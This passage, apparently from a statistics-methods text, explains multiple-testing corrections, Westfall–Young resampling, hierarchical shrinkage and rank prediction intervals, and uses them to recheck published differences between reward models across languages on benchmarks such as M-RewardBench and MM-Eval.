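*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a free software library of the same name, applied Holm's procedure to the published MMLU accuracies of nine language models. MMLU has 14,042 questions, almost five times as many as M-RewardBench has preference pairs per language. After correction for all 36 pairs of models, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 1.3 points (GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B), 1.0 point (Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B) and 0.8 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o).

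Without correction, all three would have passed, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 by the normal approximation. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of them by three, because three tests remained at that step, which gives 0.065. The other two have the same adjusted value because an adjusted p-value cannot be lower than the one before it. Benjamini–Hochberg would have kept all eight gaps, since its thresholds for the last three of 36 p-values lie between 0.047 and 0.05.

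Three is probably too many, because Chandrahas had only total accuracies and had to treat the models' results as independent. If GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed on 10% of the questions, even the 0.8-point gap would be significant in a paired test after correction. However, the calculation treats all questions as independent, although they come from 57 subjects, and the published accuracies may come from different test procedures.

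Using too few random shuffles to calculate p-values can prevent any difference from being significant after correction. In the same case, Chandrahas calculated the p-values by shuffling results at random, and the five clear gaps all have an adjusted value of 0.0036. That is 36 × 0.0001, which suggests about 10,000 shuffles, since the smallest p-value a shuffling test can give is 1/(number of shuffles + 1). With 990 comparisons and the same number of shuffles, the smallest possible adjusted value would be 0.099, so no difference, however large, could be significant at the first step. A table of that size needs at least 20,000 shuffles, and preferably many more.

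### Resampling whole items

Bonferroni and Holm make no use of the dependence that parallel items create between languages. The method that Peter Westfall and Stanley Young published in 1993 estimates it from the item-level results and sets a lower threshold. For two reward models in 22 languages, it works as follows:

1. For each item in each language, record +1 if only A is correct, −1 if only B is correct, and 0 otherwise.
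2. In each language, divide the average by its standard error.
3. Toss a coin for each item. If it lands heads, reverse the sign of that item's results in all 22 languages at once, as if A and B had swapped places.
4. Recalculate the 22 statistics and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many thousands of times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the threshold for the original statistics.

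Step 3 has to treat all translations of an item together, because shuffling each language separately would destroy the dependence between languages that the method uses. A more powerful version removes the languages with significant results and repeats the procedure on the rest. *Multiple testing* (2026), an overview of these methods, compares this to moving from Bonferroni to Holm. With more than two models, a team can resample whole items, keeping each item's results for every model and language together, as in the max-statistic bootstrap for rankings.

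*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that, under certain assumptions, the procedure's threshold comes close to the best possible one as the number of tests grows. The reduction in items can still be small. For 22 languages, Bonferroni requires a difference of 3.05 standard errors. If the statistics for any two languages had a correlation of 0.28, the value that Miller's results on translated maths problems imply for a single model, the threshold would be about 3.01 and the team would need about 2% fewer items. With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would fall to 2.93 and the team would need 6% fewer. Only a correlation near 0.9 would make a large difference, lowering the threshold to 2.49 and the number of items by about a quarter.

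Resampling helps more when some languages have very small test sets. With 40 Catalan chat pairs and ψ = 0.15, two models disagree on about six pairs. Even if A wins all six, an exact McNemar test gives p = 0.03, far above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0023 for 22 languages. Catalan can't reach significance, but including it still makes the correction stricter for the other languages. *Swap distance minimization shapes the order of subject, object and verb* (2026) had the same problem in testing a theory of word order across many language families, some with a single language. It used a variant of Westfall–Young that resamples the smallest p-value instead of the largest statistic, which accounts for tests that cannot reach small p-values. A simpler solution is to set a minimum number of items before looking at the results and exclude languages that fall below it.

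### The price in items

A stricter threshold requires more items for the same power. For m tests with a Bonferroni correction, the number of items grows by a factor of

[(z₁₋α/₍₂ₘ₎ + 0.84) / 2.80]²

The table assumes 80% power for each comparison and ψ = 0.15.

| Tests | Example | Threshold (standard errors) | Items, relative to one test | Pairs needed for a 2-point difference | Detectable with 2,869 pairs | Detectable with 91 pairs |
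|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one planned comparison | 1.96 | 1 | 2,900 | 2.0 points | 11.4 points |
| 23 | two models in 22 languages and English | 3.07 | 1.9 | 5,700 | 2.8 | 15.9 |
| 45 | ten models in one language | 3.26 | 2.1 | 6,300 | 3.0 | 16.7 |
| 990 | ten models in 22 languages | 4.05 | 3.1 | 9,000 | 3.5 | 19.9 |

Going from one test to 23 nearly doubles the number of items needed, while going from 23 to 990 adds only about 60%. Correcting for the whole table is therefore practical on a large benchmark. In the Arabic example with ten models and ψ = 0.20, correcting for all 990 comparisons raises the gap needed for significance from 2.7 points to 3.4. The same five levels remain, though two of the gaps between them are only 3.5 points. With 91 pairs, hardly any realistic difference is still significant after the correction.

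The number of extra items Benjamini–Hochberg requires depends on the share of comparisons that turn out significant, and hardly at all on the total number of comparisons. If half are significant, the final threshold is 0.025 and the team needs 1.2 times as many items as for one test. If a tenth are significant, the team needs 1.7 times as many.

When each comparison has 80% power, the chance of detecting every real difference in the table can be lower than 80%. A team should also say which of its tests had too little power to be informative. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* calculates the power of each comparison at the corrected threshold, draws a conclusion only if that power is at least 80%, and otherwise reports just the estimate and its interval. Under this rule, a multilingual table would report an underpowered Swahili comparison as an estimate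 with an interval instead of a tie.

### Counting the languages in which one model is better

Researchers often want to claim that A beats B in some number of languages, such as "at least 15 of 22". Counting the languages with p < 0.05 does not establish this, because some of those results may be false positives. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) distinguish estimating how many languages show an advantage from identifying which ones do, and recommend Holm's procedure for identifying them.

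To estimate the number, they ask for u = 1, 2, 3 and so on whether the data rule out that A is better in fewer than u of the N languages. If A were better in at most u − 1 languages, at least N − u + 1 would remain in which it was not. So the method sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and tests whether the rest could all come from languages without an advantage. Let p₍ᵢ₎ be the i-th smallest p-value. There are two ways to combine them:

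Bonferroni: (N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

Fisher: the probability that a chi-squared variable with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom is at least −2 Σ ln p₍ᵢ₎, summed from i = u to N

The answer is the largest u for which this result, and the result for every smaller u, is at most 0.05. We can then be 95% confident that A is better in at least u languages. For the ten p-values above, the Bonferroni version gives 0.005, 0.027, 0.044 and 0.084 for u = 1 to 4, so A is better in at least three languages, the same number that Holm's method identifies.

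Fisher's version combines weak evidence from several datasets. Dror and colleagues compared two programs that analyse sentence structure, Mate and Redshift, on seven kinds of English text. Mate scored higher on all seven, but only two p-values were below 0.05, and Holm's procedure could identify only one kind of text on which Mate was better. Fisher's version showed that Mate was better on at least five, because all seven p-values were below 0.17, which would be unlikely if most of Mate's leads were luck.

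That argument fails if the tests' chance errors are correlated. In a simulation with 100 datasets, some of them correlated, and no real differences, Fisher's version overestimated the number of datasets with a real difference in 23% of runs and the Bonferroni version did so in 4.6%. Counting p-values below 0.05 overestimated it in 94%. Dror and colleagues regard two datasets as dependent if one is a transformation of the other, which describes translated benchmarks such as M-RewardBench. Only the Bonferroni version is safe for these benchmarks. Fisher's version could suit a benchmark with separately written items in each language.

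Dror and colleagues' multilingual example also shows how the method can go wrong. It compares two taggers, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on, in 23 languages. When they tested whether MIMICK was better, 11 p-values were below 0.05, Holm's procedure identified six languages, and Fisher's version gave a count of 16. They present these as languages in which MIMICK is better. But in their own accuracy figures, MIMICK leads in only 13 languages, and CHAR→TAG leads in three of the six identified by Holm's procedure: Tamil (by 3.4 points), Basque and Indonesian.

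The p-values apparently measure whether the taggers differ, regardless of which is ahead. Testing each direction separately with Holm's procedure gives three languages for MIMICK (Hungarian, Chinese and Czech) and three for CHAR→TAG. The published p-values are all below 0.5, which suggests that each is one-sided in favour of the leading tagger. If so, the count for MIMICK under Fisher's version also drops, from 16 to three. Neither tagger is clearly better across languages. Anyone who counts languages this way should use one-sided tests and publish the count in both directions.

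### Shrinking the estimates instead

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, reject the premise of these corrections. Two models, like two schools or two US states, are almost never exactly equal, so it makes little sense to guard against findings where the true difference is zero. The errors that matter are getting the sign wrong or greatly misjudging the size. Corrections widen the intervals without changing the estimates, and they can make exaggeration worse. On 91 pairs with ψ = 0.15, a difference must reach 12.4 points to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 22 languages, so a true difference of 3 points would appear at least four times too large whenever it was significant.

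Gelman and colleagues propose a hierarchical model, which treats the true differences in all languages as draws from one distribution. Let μ be the mean of that distribution and τ its standard deviation. If d is the measured difference in a language and s its standard error, the model's estimate for that language is

w × d + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The less precise the measurement, the further the estimate moves towards the mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage or partial pooling. Suppose A leads B by 1 point on average and τ is 2 points. In Swahili, with 93 pairs, s is about 4 points and w is 0.2, so a measured lead of 8 points shrinks to 2.4. With 2,869 pairs, w would be 0.88 and the estimate would be 7.2.

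When languages have equal standard errors, shrinkage also divides each test statistic by √(1 + s²/τ²), so fewer comparisons are significant. In a simulation of eight schools with small true differences, 7% of ordinary comparisons were significant, and 63% of those had the right sign. With the hierarchical model, 0.5% were significant and 89% of those had the right sign. At least one comparison was significant in 47% of ordinary analyses and 5% of hierarchical ones. When the true differences are large, the model hardly shrinks the estimates. For average maths scores in the US states, it produced a larger number of confident comparisons than the false discovery rate correction that the National Center for Education Statistics uses.

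This approach helps with multilingual data because estimates for languages with few items also draw on data from the other languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues chose a hierarchical model for their 63 languages partly because many combinations of language and benchmark had only one result. But the approach assumes that nobody knows in advance which languages will have larger or smaller differences. Gelman and colleagues say that such knowledge belongs in the model but can be difficult to include.

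Suppose A's training data contained almost no Swahili, and its true accuracy in Swahili is 12 points below B's. If a test with 93 pairs measured a difference of exactly −12, a hierarchical model would estimate −1.6, with a 95% interval from −5.1 to 1.9. That interval includes zero but not the true difference of −12. With a Bonferroni correction for 22 languages, the result would also narrowly miss significance, but the estimate would stay at −12, so readers could see the large gap and ask for more data.

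Davey and colleagues found such an exception in Basque, where chatbots' answers were significantly less alike than people's, although they were more alike in the other 12 languages. Shrinking the Basque estimate towards those of the other 12 would have hidden part of that reversal. Shrinkage is strongest for languages with the least test data, which are often the ones where a reward model is most likely to behave differently.

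The problem is smaller if the model shrinks each estimate towards the value expected for a language with the same script, family and resource class, instead of towards the overall mean. Using a distribution with heavier tails also helps, because it allows a few languages to be far from the rest. Neither change helps much if the benchmark has only one or two languages of the relevant kind. Ogle et al. (2019), writing about ecological data, note that hierarchical models still lack a clear procedure for multiple testing, although partial pooling may make one unnecessary. Publishing the raw difference next to the shrunken one lets readers see how much of the estimate comes from other languages.

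### Predicting a rank in an untested language

Corrections and shrinkage help with the languages in a table, but someone choosing a reward model for Yoruba may find no Yoruba column. Neuhof and Benjamini's prediction interval for a model's rank on a new task applies here, with languages as tasks. With 22 languages, and rank 1 for the best model, the calculation is:

1. Construct the model's rank interval in each language, with an error rate of α₁, such as 5%.
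2. Sort the 22 lower limits, and separately the 22 upper limits.
3. Choose a second error rate α₂, and let k be 23 × α₂/2, rounded down.
4. The prediction interval runs from the k-th lowest lower limit to the k-th highest upper limit.

If the new language comes from the same population as the tested ones, its lower limit is equally likely to take any of the 23 positions among the lower limits. The probability that it falls below the k-th lowest is therefore at most k/23, and the probability that its upper limit falls above the k-th highest has the same bound. After allowing for possible error in the new language's own rank interval, the guarantee is at least 1 − α₁ − α₂.

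With k = 1, the interval runs from the lowest to the highest limit seen in any tested language, and the guarantee is 86%. If a model's rank intervals reach 2 in its best language and 9 in its worst, the interval for its rank in a new language would be 2 to 9. With α₂ = 50%, k is 5, so the interval is narrower but the guarantee is only 45%. The method is cautious, though. In simulations with 200 observations per model, α₂ = 50%, and no ties or correlations between models, the intervals contained 73% to 82% of the ranks on new tasks.

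In one simulation with ten models and 60 tasks, increasing the observations per model from 10 to 200 reduced the average width of the rank intervals from 83% to 45% of the full range. Most of the remaining width came from real changes in rank between tasks. Using 20 tasks instead of 60 barely changed the width. A model's rank intervals for each language show whether more items would help. If most of them are wide, the test sets are too small, but if they are narrow and far apart, the model's rank really depends on the language.

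The guarantee requires a random sample of languages, but benchmark builders choose languages for which they can get data. Davey and colleagues kept the 13 languages in which most prompts had at least three human answers. The study behind the tagging example picked its 23 languages for variety, but only from the 44 that two existing datasets shared. Languages usually go untested because they have little data, which is also a reason to expect reward models to do worse in them and possibly to rank in a different order.

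Neuhof and Benjamini checked their method by setting aside ten randomly chosen MMLU subjects, which tests it under its own assumption. For languages, a harder and more informative check would set aside the lowest-resource languages in the benchmark, build the intervals from the others, and count how many of the held-out ranks fall inside. If many fall outside, the intervals are no guide to ranks in Yoruba. If they fall inside, that supports extending the ranking to languages with slightly fewer resources, but a buyer who needs a reward model for Yoruba still needs test pairs in Yoruba.

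## Which published differences between languages survive

Published tables of reward model accuracy contain enough data to check many of the claims based on them. The standard errors, thresholds and tests below are new calculations from the published scores, not results from the papers. Unless stated otherwise, they treat preference pairs as independent and weight them equally. Where a paper rounds its scores to a tenth of a point, the true value of a reported difference within 0.1 of a threshold could be above or below that threshold.

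### GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-4o

In the results of Gureja and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo scores higher than GPT-4o in all 22 languages. Its smallest lead is 0.9 points, in Greek, and its largest is 3.9 points, in Hindi. Checking which of these leads hold up takes three steps:

1. Assume a discordance rate, such as ψ = 0.15. With 2,869 pairs, the standard error of each lead is √(0.15 / 2,869), or 0.72 points.
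2. Correct for 22 tests. Bonferroni requires 3.05 standard errors, which is 2.2 points.
3. Count the leads above that. There are 13.

The answer changes a lot with ψ, and also with the weights of the four sections.

| ψ | Lead needed (Bonferroni) | Leads that pass | Leads that pass with Holm | Leads that pass if the four sections count equally (Bonferroni) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.80 points | 17 | 20 | 15 |
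| 0.15 | 2.21 | 13 | 15 | 8 |
| 0.20 | 2.55 | 9 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2.85 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

Without ψ, a reader can't tell whether GPT-4 Turbo is demonstrably better in six languages or in 17. The formula that Card and colleagues fitted to older language models gives ψ = 0.13 for these accuracies, and at that value 15 of GPT-4 Turbo's leads would survive a Bonferroni correction. That value is a guess, but anyone with the item-level verdicts could calculate ψ directly.

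The average lead of 2.4 points is much more secure. In the worst case, all 22 versions of a pair give identical results and count as one observation. At ψ = 0.15, the average lead would still be 3.4 standard errors, enough to pass a correction for all 45 comparisons among the top ten models. The two accuracies allow ψ to be at most 0.35, which would mean the judges never erred on the same pair. Even then, the lead would be 2.2 standard errors (p = 0.03). GPT-4 Turbo was therefore the better judge on average over these languages, though we can't tell from the table in which ones.

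### Two models that change places

URM Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B have almost the same average, and each leads in 11 languages, but most of these leads are too small to distinguish from chance. URM's 1.8-point lead in German would remain significant after correcting for 22 tests only if ψ were below 0.10. That is unlikely because URM is a trained scorer and Gemma is a prompted judge, and ψ would be about 0.36 if their errors were unrelated.

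Gemma's 11-point lead in Hebrew passes at any ψ. If the two models never erred on the same Hebrew pair, ψ would be 0.61 and the lead would still be 7.6 standard errors. For ψ between 0.15 and 0.25, five other differences also pass. Gemma leads in Hindi (3.9 points), Romanian (3.3) and Greek (3.0), and URM leads in Chinese (3.7) and Vietnamese (2.9). If the two models' errors are unrelated, only the differences in Hebrew, Hindi and Chinese pass, but these still show that the better model depends on the language.

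URM's Hebrew score of 64.0% is also odd because its next-lowest score is 72.9%, in Hindi, and the model it derives from, Llama 3.1 8B, doesn't seem unusually weak in Hebrew. As a prompted judge, Llama scores 64.1% in Hebrew, slightly above its own average of 63.8%. Training on preferences may have hurt URM's Hebrew, but a fault in how the test fed Hebrew text to the model could also have produced the low score. A significance test can't distinguish these explanations, so it would be worth rerunning the evaluation before warning Hebrew users about this model.

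### Variation between languages and sampling noise

Gureja and colleagues also give the variance of each model's scores across the 22 languages. Sampling error would produce some of that variance even if a model were equally accurate in every language. For a model with average accuracy a and a separate sample of n pairs in each language, the expected variance is a(1 − a)/n. For GPT-4 Turbo this is 0.835 × 0.165 / 2,869, or 0.48 squared percentage points.

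| Model | Type | Average accuracy | Published variance | Expected from sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | prompted judge | 83.5% | 0.7 | 0.48 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | prompted judge | 76.6 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 81.1 | 1.2 | 0.53 | 2.2 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | prompted judge | 71.9 | 3.4 | 0.70 | 4.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | prompted judge | 60.9 | 8.6 | 0.83 | 10 |
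| URM Llama 3.1 8B | trained scorer | 76.2 | 11.8 | 0.63 | 19 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | DPO-tuned model | 68.1 | 25.0 | 0.76 | 33 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | trained scorer | 66.9 | 41.6 | 0.77 | 54 |

With 22 separate samples, chance alone would push the ratio above about 1.5 only 5% of the time. In the full results, 19 of the 23 models exceed that. Tülu 2.5 13B RM is the most extreme case. It scores 75.2% in Portuguese and 56.3% in Hindi, a gap large enough to conclude without item-level data that the model is worse in Hindi.

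GPT-4 Turbo is harder to judge because one correction lowers the expected variance and another raises it. A pair that is hard in one language tends to be hard in the others, which moves all 22 scores together and leaves less noise in the differences between them. If results for the same pair in two languages have a correlation of ρ, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ. Counting the four sections equally, however, raises the expected variance from 0.48 to 0.68. With equal sections and no correlation, GPT-4 Turbo's variation across languages is consistent with chance (p = 0.33). If every pair counts equally and ρ is 0.28, the value implied by Miller's results on translated maths problems, p is about 0.001.

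Cochran's Q, a test that the statistician William Cochran published in 1950, settles the matter when the item-level results are available. It extends McNemar's test from two sets of results on the same items to any number. Let k be the number of languages, Cⱼ the number of pairs the model gets right in language j, Rᵢ the number of languages in which it gets pair i right, and N the total number of correct results. Then

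Q = (k − 1) × (k Σ Cⱼ² − N²) / (k N − Σ Rᵢ²)

If the model is equally accurate in all languages, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For 22 languages, a value above 32.7 is significant at the 5% level. Pairs that the model gets right in every language, or wrong in every language, add nothing to the denominator, just as agreements drop out of McNemar's test, which is the special case k = 2.

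A published table contains every Cⱼ but none of the Rᵢ, so a reader can calculate the numerator of Q but not the denominator. A significant Q shows only that some languages differ. Identifying which ones requires McNemar tests between pairs of languages, with a correction for up to 231 tests. Because Q counts every preference pair equally, a benchmark that weights its sections needs a separate Q for each section.

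Gureja and colleagues conclude that prompted judges are more stable across languages than trained scorers and DPO-tuned models, and this holds up well. None of the 14 prompted judges has a variance above 8.6, while seven of the nine other models are above 11. The two exceptions, StableLM Zephyr 3B and Qwen1.5 4B Chat, have average accuracies of 60.5% and 53.3%. A model that mostly guesses scores about 50% in every language, so low accuracy can explain their low variance. It may also partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B as a prompted judge has a variance of 3.8, against 11.8 for URM, which shares its origin. Llama is 12 points less accurate than URM.

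A newer table suggests that the pattern persists. *CroCo* compares Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scorer trained on English preferences, with the prompted judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In the six languages listed separately (German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese), the judge leads by 0.2 to 0.9 points. At ψ = 0.10, none of these leads would be significant even if it were the only one tested. Averaged over the whole benchmark, the judge leads by 2.6 points (90.8% against 88.2%), which is at least 3.2 standard errors even if the two models' errors are unrelated and all translations of a pair behave alike.

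The languages missing from the table must therefore account for most of the difference. Excluding the six listed languages from the overall averages leaves about 90.6% for Qwen and 87.3% for Skywork. Skywork, the trained scorer, scores more than three points lower on the remaining languages than on the six West European ones, while Qwen, the judge, scores less than one point lower. Someone choosing a reward model for Hindi or Persian would need the results for those languages, which the table omits.

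### Small test sets and the ± figures in MM-Eval

Son and colleagues print a ± figure after each accuracy in their main table, such as 64.14 ± 13.6 for URM on safety. This figure is the standard deviation of the model's scores across languages, not a margin of error, so it includes both real differences between languages and sampling noise. With about 91 safety pairs per language and an accuracy of 64%, sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 5.0 points.

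| Model | Safety accuracy | Published ± | Expected from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.8% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.6 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4 | 42.6 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.7 | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 | 13.6 | 5.0 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | 40.4 | 23.2 | 5.1 |

With ten languages, the spread must be about 1.4 times the expected value to be significant. The three GPT models in the table fall below that threshold, and the three trained scorers easily exceed it. For Skywork and Tülu, the per-language scores imply spreads of 9.6 and 25.3 points, even larger than the published ones.

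Tülu's result also shows that a difference in score between languages may not reflect a difference in the ability to tell answers apart. On these safety pairs, Tülu prefers the refusal in 15% of cases in English and 80% in Thai, a 65-point gap that would survive any correction for multiple tests. But GPT-3.5's score of 7.8% shows that a judge can reliably prefer the harmful reply. Tülu evidently does so in English too, so its low English score is not due to a failure to tell the answers apart.

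The chat section is too small for most comparisons between languages. With 40 to 97 pairs per language, sampling alone would produce a spread of about six points, and the published spreads for the 12 models run from 1.7 to 9.6. Only GPT-3.5's 9.6 is significant by itself, and if the tests were independent, at least one of the 12 would give such a result by chance 46% of the time. GPT-4o gets 37 of 41 Chinese pairs right (90%) and 61 of 92 Spanish pairs (66%), but that 24-point gap is 2.9 standard errors, just short of the 3.0 required after correcting for all 21 comparisons between languages.

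A small ± across languages does not mean that each language's score is precise. The reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM scores 73.65 ± 1.7 on chat, where the ± is small because the languages happened to give similar results. At that accuracy, a score on the 40 Catalan pairs has a 95% interval of about ±14 points.

M-RewardBench's translation section is similarly small, with 100 pairs for each direction and difficulty level, so a score of 60% has an interval of about ±10 points. Gureja and colleagues report that reward models usually do better at judging translations out of English, but that the opposite is true for the hard German pairs. In their full results, however, 16 of the 23 models score higher on hard translations from English into German than on the reverse, with averages of 59.5% into German and 56.6% into English. All 23 models judged the same 200 pairs, so neither pattern is strong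 evidence about German translation in general.

### The drop from English

Gureja and colleagues report that every model they tested scores lower on the multilingual benchmark than on the English one. The average drop is 3% for prompted judges and more than 8% for trained scorers and DPO-tuned models. Of the 40 section-level changes they report for the ten best models, 37 are drops and three are gains.

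The table below assumes ψ = 0.15 and a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests. It also assumes that the average over 22 languages is as noisy as the result for a single language, which makes the thresholds stricter than necessary.

| Section | Pairs | Drop needed | Average drop | Models above the threshold, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 296 | 7.3 points | 6.3 points | 3 |
| Chat-hard | 407 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 4 |
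| Safety | 736 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Reasoning | 1,430 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2 |

Hardly any of the models has a chat drop near the average of 6.3 points. URM and Tülu 2 13B DPO lose more than 20 points each and BTRM Qwen 2 7B loses 10, while the seven prompted judges lose between 0.6 and 2.8. The two largest drops would exceed the threshold at any plausible ψ, and the seven small ones are well below it.

Those small drops may also come from the filtering for M-RewardBench. The English benchmark has 358 chat pairs and 456 chat-hard pairs, so the filtering removed 62 and 49, and only five from the other two sections. Gureja and colleagues do not say whether they removed the same pairs before calculating the English scores. If they did not, a judge that got all 62 of the removed chat pairs right and 94% of the others would score 95% in English. It would then appear to lose a point in translation even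 if it made no additional errors.

The drop is smaller for newer models. *mR3* reports results on both benchmarks for several systems from 2025. Qwen3-14B scores 89.7% in English and 88.5% on M-RewardBench, and GPT-OSS-120B scores 90.3% and 89.1%. Qwen3-4B loses 3.5 points. M-Prometheus-7B, a judge trained on several languages, scores 0.7 points higher on the multilingual version. The different selection of pairs could produce a drop of about one point, so these results don't establish that the best of these models judge English better. They do rule out an average loss for those models as large as URM's or Tülu's in 2024. An average can still conceal poor performance in one language, as URM's does for Hebrew.

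*mR3* also gives a ± figure, but here it means the standard deviation over five runs on the same pairs. It is 0.08 points for mR3-Qwen3-14B and 0.06 for GPT-OSS-120B. On M-RewardBench, mR3-Qwen3-14B leads by 89.18% to 89.05%, which is 2.9 standard errors if runs are the units, but that leaves out the sampling of pairs. At ψ = 0.08, the standard error from sampling pairs is 0.3 to 0.5 points, depending on how alike the translations are, so a lead of 0.13 points is no evidence of a difference. On MM-Eval the lead is one point. At ψ = 0.12 that would be about 2.1 standard errors, which is enough for a single planned comparison but not for a table with 23 systems.

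### More data, higher scores

Gureja and colleagues also claim that reward models do better in languages with more data. The 23 models in their full results average 66.8% on the six languages in class 3 of the Joshi scale, 67.7% on the eleven in class 4, and 69.4% on the four in class 5. (These figures leave out Chinese, which has two classes.) Because the claim is about languages in general, each language counts as one observation. A straight line fitted to the 21 language averages rises by 1.3 points per class (95% interval −0.1 to 2.6, p = 0.06). More pairs per language would hardly narrow that interval, because most of the scatter comes from real differences between languages in the same class.

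The highest average, 70.5% for Portuguese, and the lowest, 64.1% for Persian, are both in class 4. (The text of the paper names Arabic as the lowest, at 62.8%. In the full table Arabic averages 66.1%, and five languages are below it.)

Script is a much better predictor. The 14 languages in Latin or Cyrillic script average 69.0% and the other eight 65.7%. That gap of 3.2 points is more than five standard errors with languages as the units. Script accounts for 59% of the variation between languages, and resource class for 17%. Splitting the languages both ways shows how little is left for the class to explain:

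| | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin or Cyrillic script | 68.5% (3 languages) | 68.7% (8) | 70.1% (3) |
| Other scripts | 65.1% (3) | 65.0% (3) | 67.4% (Japanese only) |

Classes 3 and 4 have nearly the same average within each row. Class 5 has a higher average, but it consists of Japanese and three West European languages close to English (German, French and Spanish). The table therefore can't show whether the difference comes from the amount of data or from similarity to English.

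The script gap also depends on the model, at 10.5 points for Tülu 2.5 13B RM and 1.1 points for GPT-4 Turbo. Even the smaller gap is 3.6 standard errors when languages are the units of analysis. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's scores contain some real differences between languages, which a test for one particular pattern can detect even when a test of overall variance is inconclusive.

None of this concerns languages with very little data. Son and colleagues report that accuracy in low-resource languages is 12.8% lower than in English on linguistics and 18.4% lower on safety. On linguistics, the only low-resource language is Galician, with 75 pairs. If all 12 models tended to fail on the same pairs, the standard error of the linguistics gap would be nearly 7 points. GPT-4o also runs against the trend, scoring 86.7% in Galician but 68.0% in German, a high-resource language.

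The evidence is stronger for some models in the safety group, which consists of Basque, Galician and Swahili. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 91.3% in English, 65.6% in Swahili and 64.5% in Basque. Both gaps are about 4.5 standard errors and remain significant after correcting for all 45 pairs of languages. In Galician, which is closely related to Portuguese, it scores 86.5%, and that gap is not significant. URM shows the same pattern, with 78% in English and Galician and just over 40% in Swahili and Basque, but it started from the Skywork model, so it is not an independent confirmation. GPT-4 scores 14 points lower in Swahili than in English, but that gap is only 1.9 standard errors, and its Japanese score is about as low. The data therefore support the conclusion that these two related reward models are worse at safety in Swahili and Basque, but not the broader conclusion that models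 are worse in low-resource languages.

*Relic* tested the same Skywork model, and a smaller one based on Llama 3.2 3B, in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. It used translations of three preference sets, PKU-SafeRLHF for safety, HH-RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness, and WebGPT for answers to questions. Each language has 700 test pairs per set, so the accuracy of a model that guesses has a standard error of 1.9 points. Two models, four languages and three sets give 24 accuracies. After a Bonferroni correction for that number, an accuracy must be at least 5.8 points from 50% to rule out guessing.

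Only six of the 24 accuracies differ reliably from 50%. Five are above it, and the highest is the Skywork model's 62.5% in Odia on safety. The sixth is the same model's 43.8% in Santali on safety, which means it prefers the worse answer more often than the better one. On HH-RLHF it scores 61.0% in Santali. That 17-point gap is more than six standard errors, so no single figure describes how well the model judges Santali.

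These are the weakest results in any of the tables, and they are consistent with a large drop in languages with very little data. The accuracy tables have no English or Hindi column, so they can't show how large the drop is. None of the eight safety accuracies corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 700. For example, 54.32% would be 380.24 pairs. The accuracies may be averages over several runs or come from a different number of pairs, so the intervals are approximate.

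As a remedy, *Relic* proposes showing the reward model labelled examples from related languages with more data before it scores an answer. This raised the Santali safety score from 43.8% to 67.9%. The method came first in all 24 combinations. After correction for 24 tests, its lead over the next-best method is significant in 20 combinations at ψ = 0.15 and in 15 at ψ = 0.25.

### English-trained against target-language reward models

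Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* that reward models for other languages work better when trained on English preference data than on data in those languages. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. Starting from the same language model, they trained one reward model on each version and tested the models on RewardBench, which they had also translated. They report that the English-trained models beat the ones trained in the language of the test by 3 to 4% on average.

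That result comes from two language models with about 3 billion parameters. The appendix has the same experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the English-trained model's lead in points.

| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +2.6 | −0.9 |
| Italian | +6.0 | +3.2 | +0.9 |
| Korean | +4.3 | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | +2.8 | +1.1 |

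Each score weights the four sections equally, which reduces the effective sample size from roughly 3,000 pairs to about 2,270. At ψ = 0.20, a lead must be at least 2.6 points to remain significant after correction for eight tests, and all eight leads for the 3B models are. At ψ = 0.30, six of the eight are large enough. Most of these leads are therefore unlikely to be due to the sampling of test pairs.

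With the 7B model, the advantage nearly disappears. The four differences average 0.4 points, and none would be significant even if it were the only one tested. The Spanish-trained 7B model averages 77.0% over the four test languages, compared with 76.0% for the English-trained one. In Chinese, the English-trained model ranks fourth of five, behind the Spanish, Korean and Italian ones. The tables list only one reward model per recipe, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

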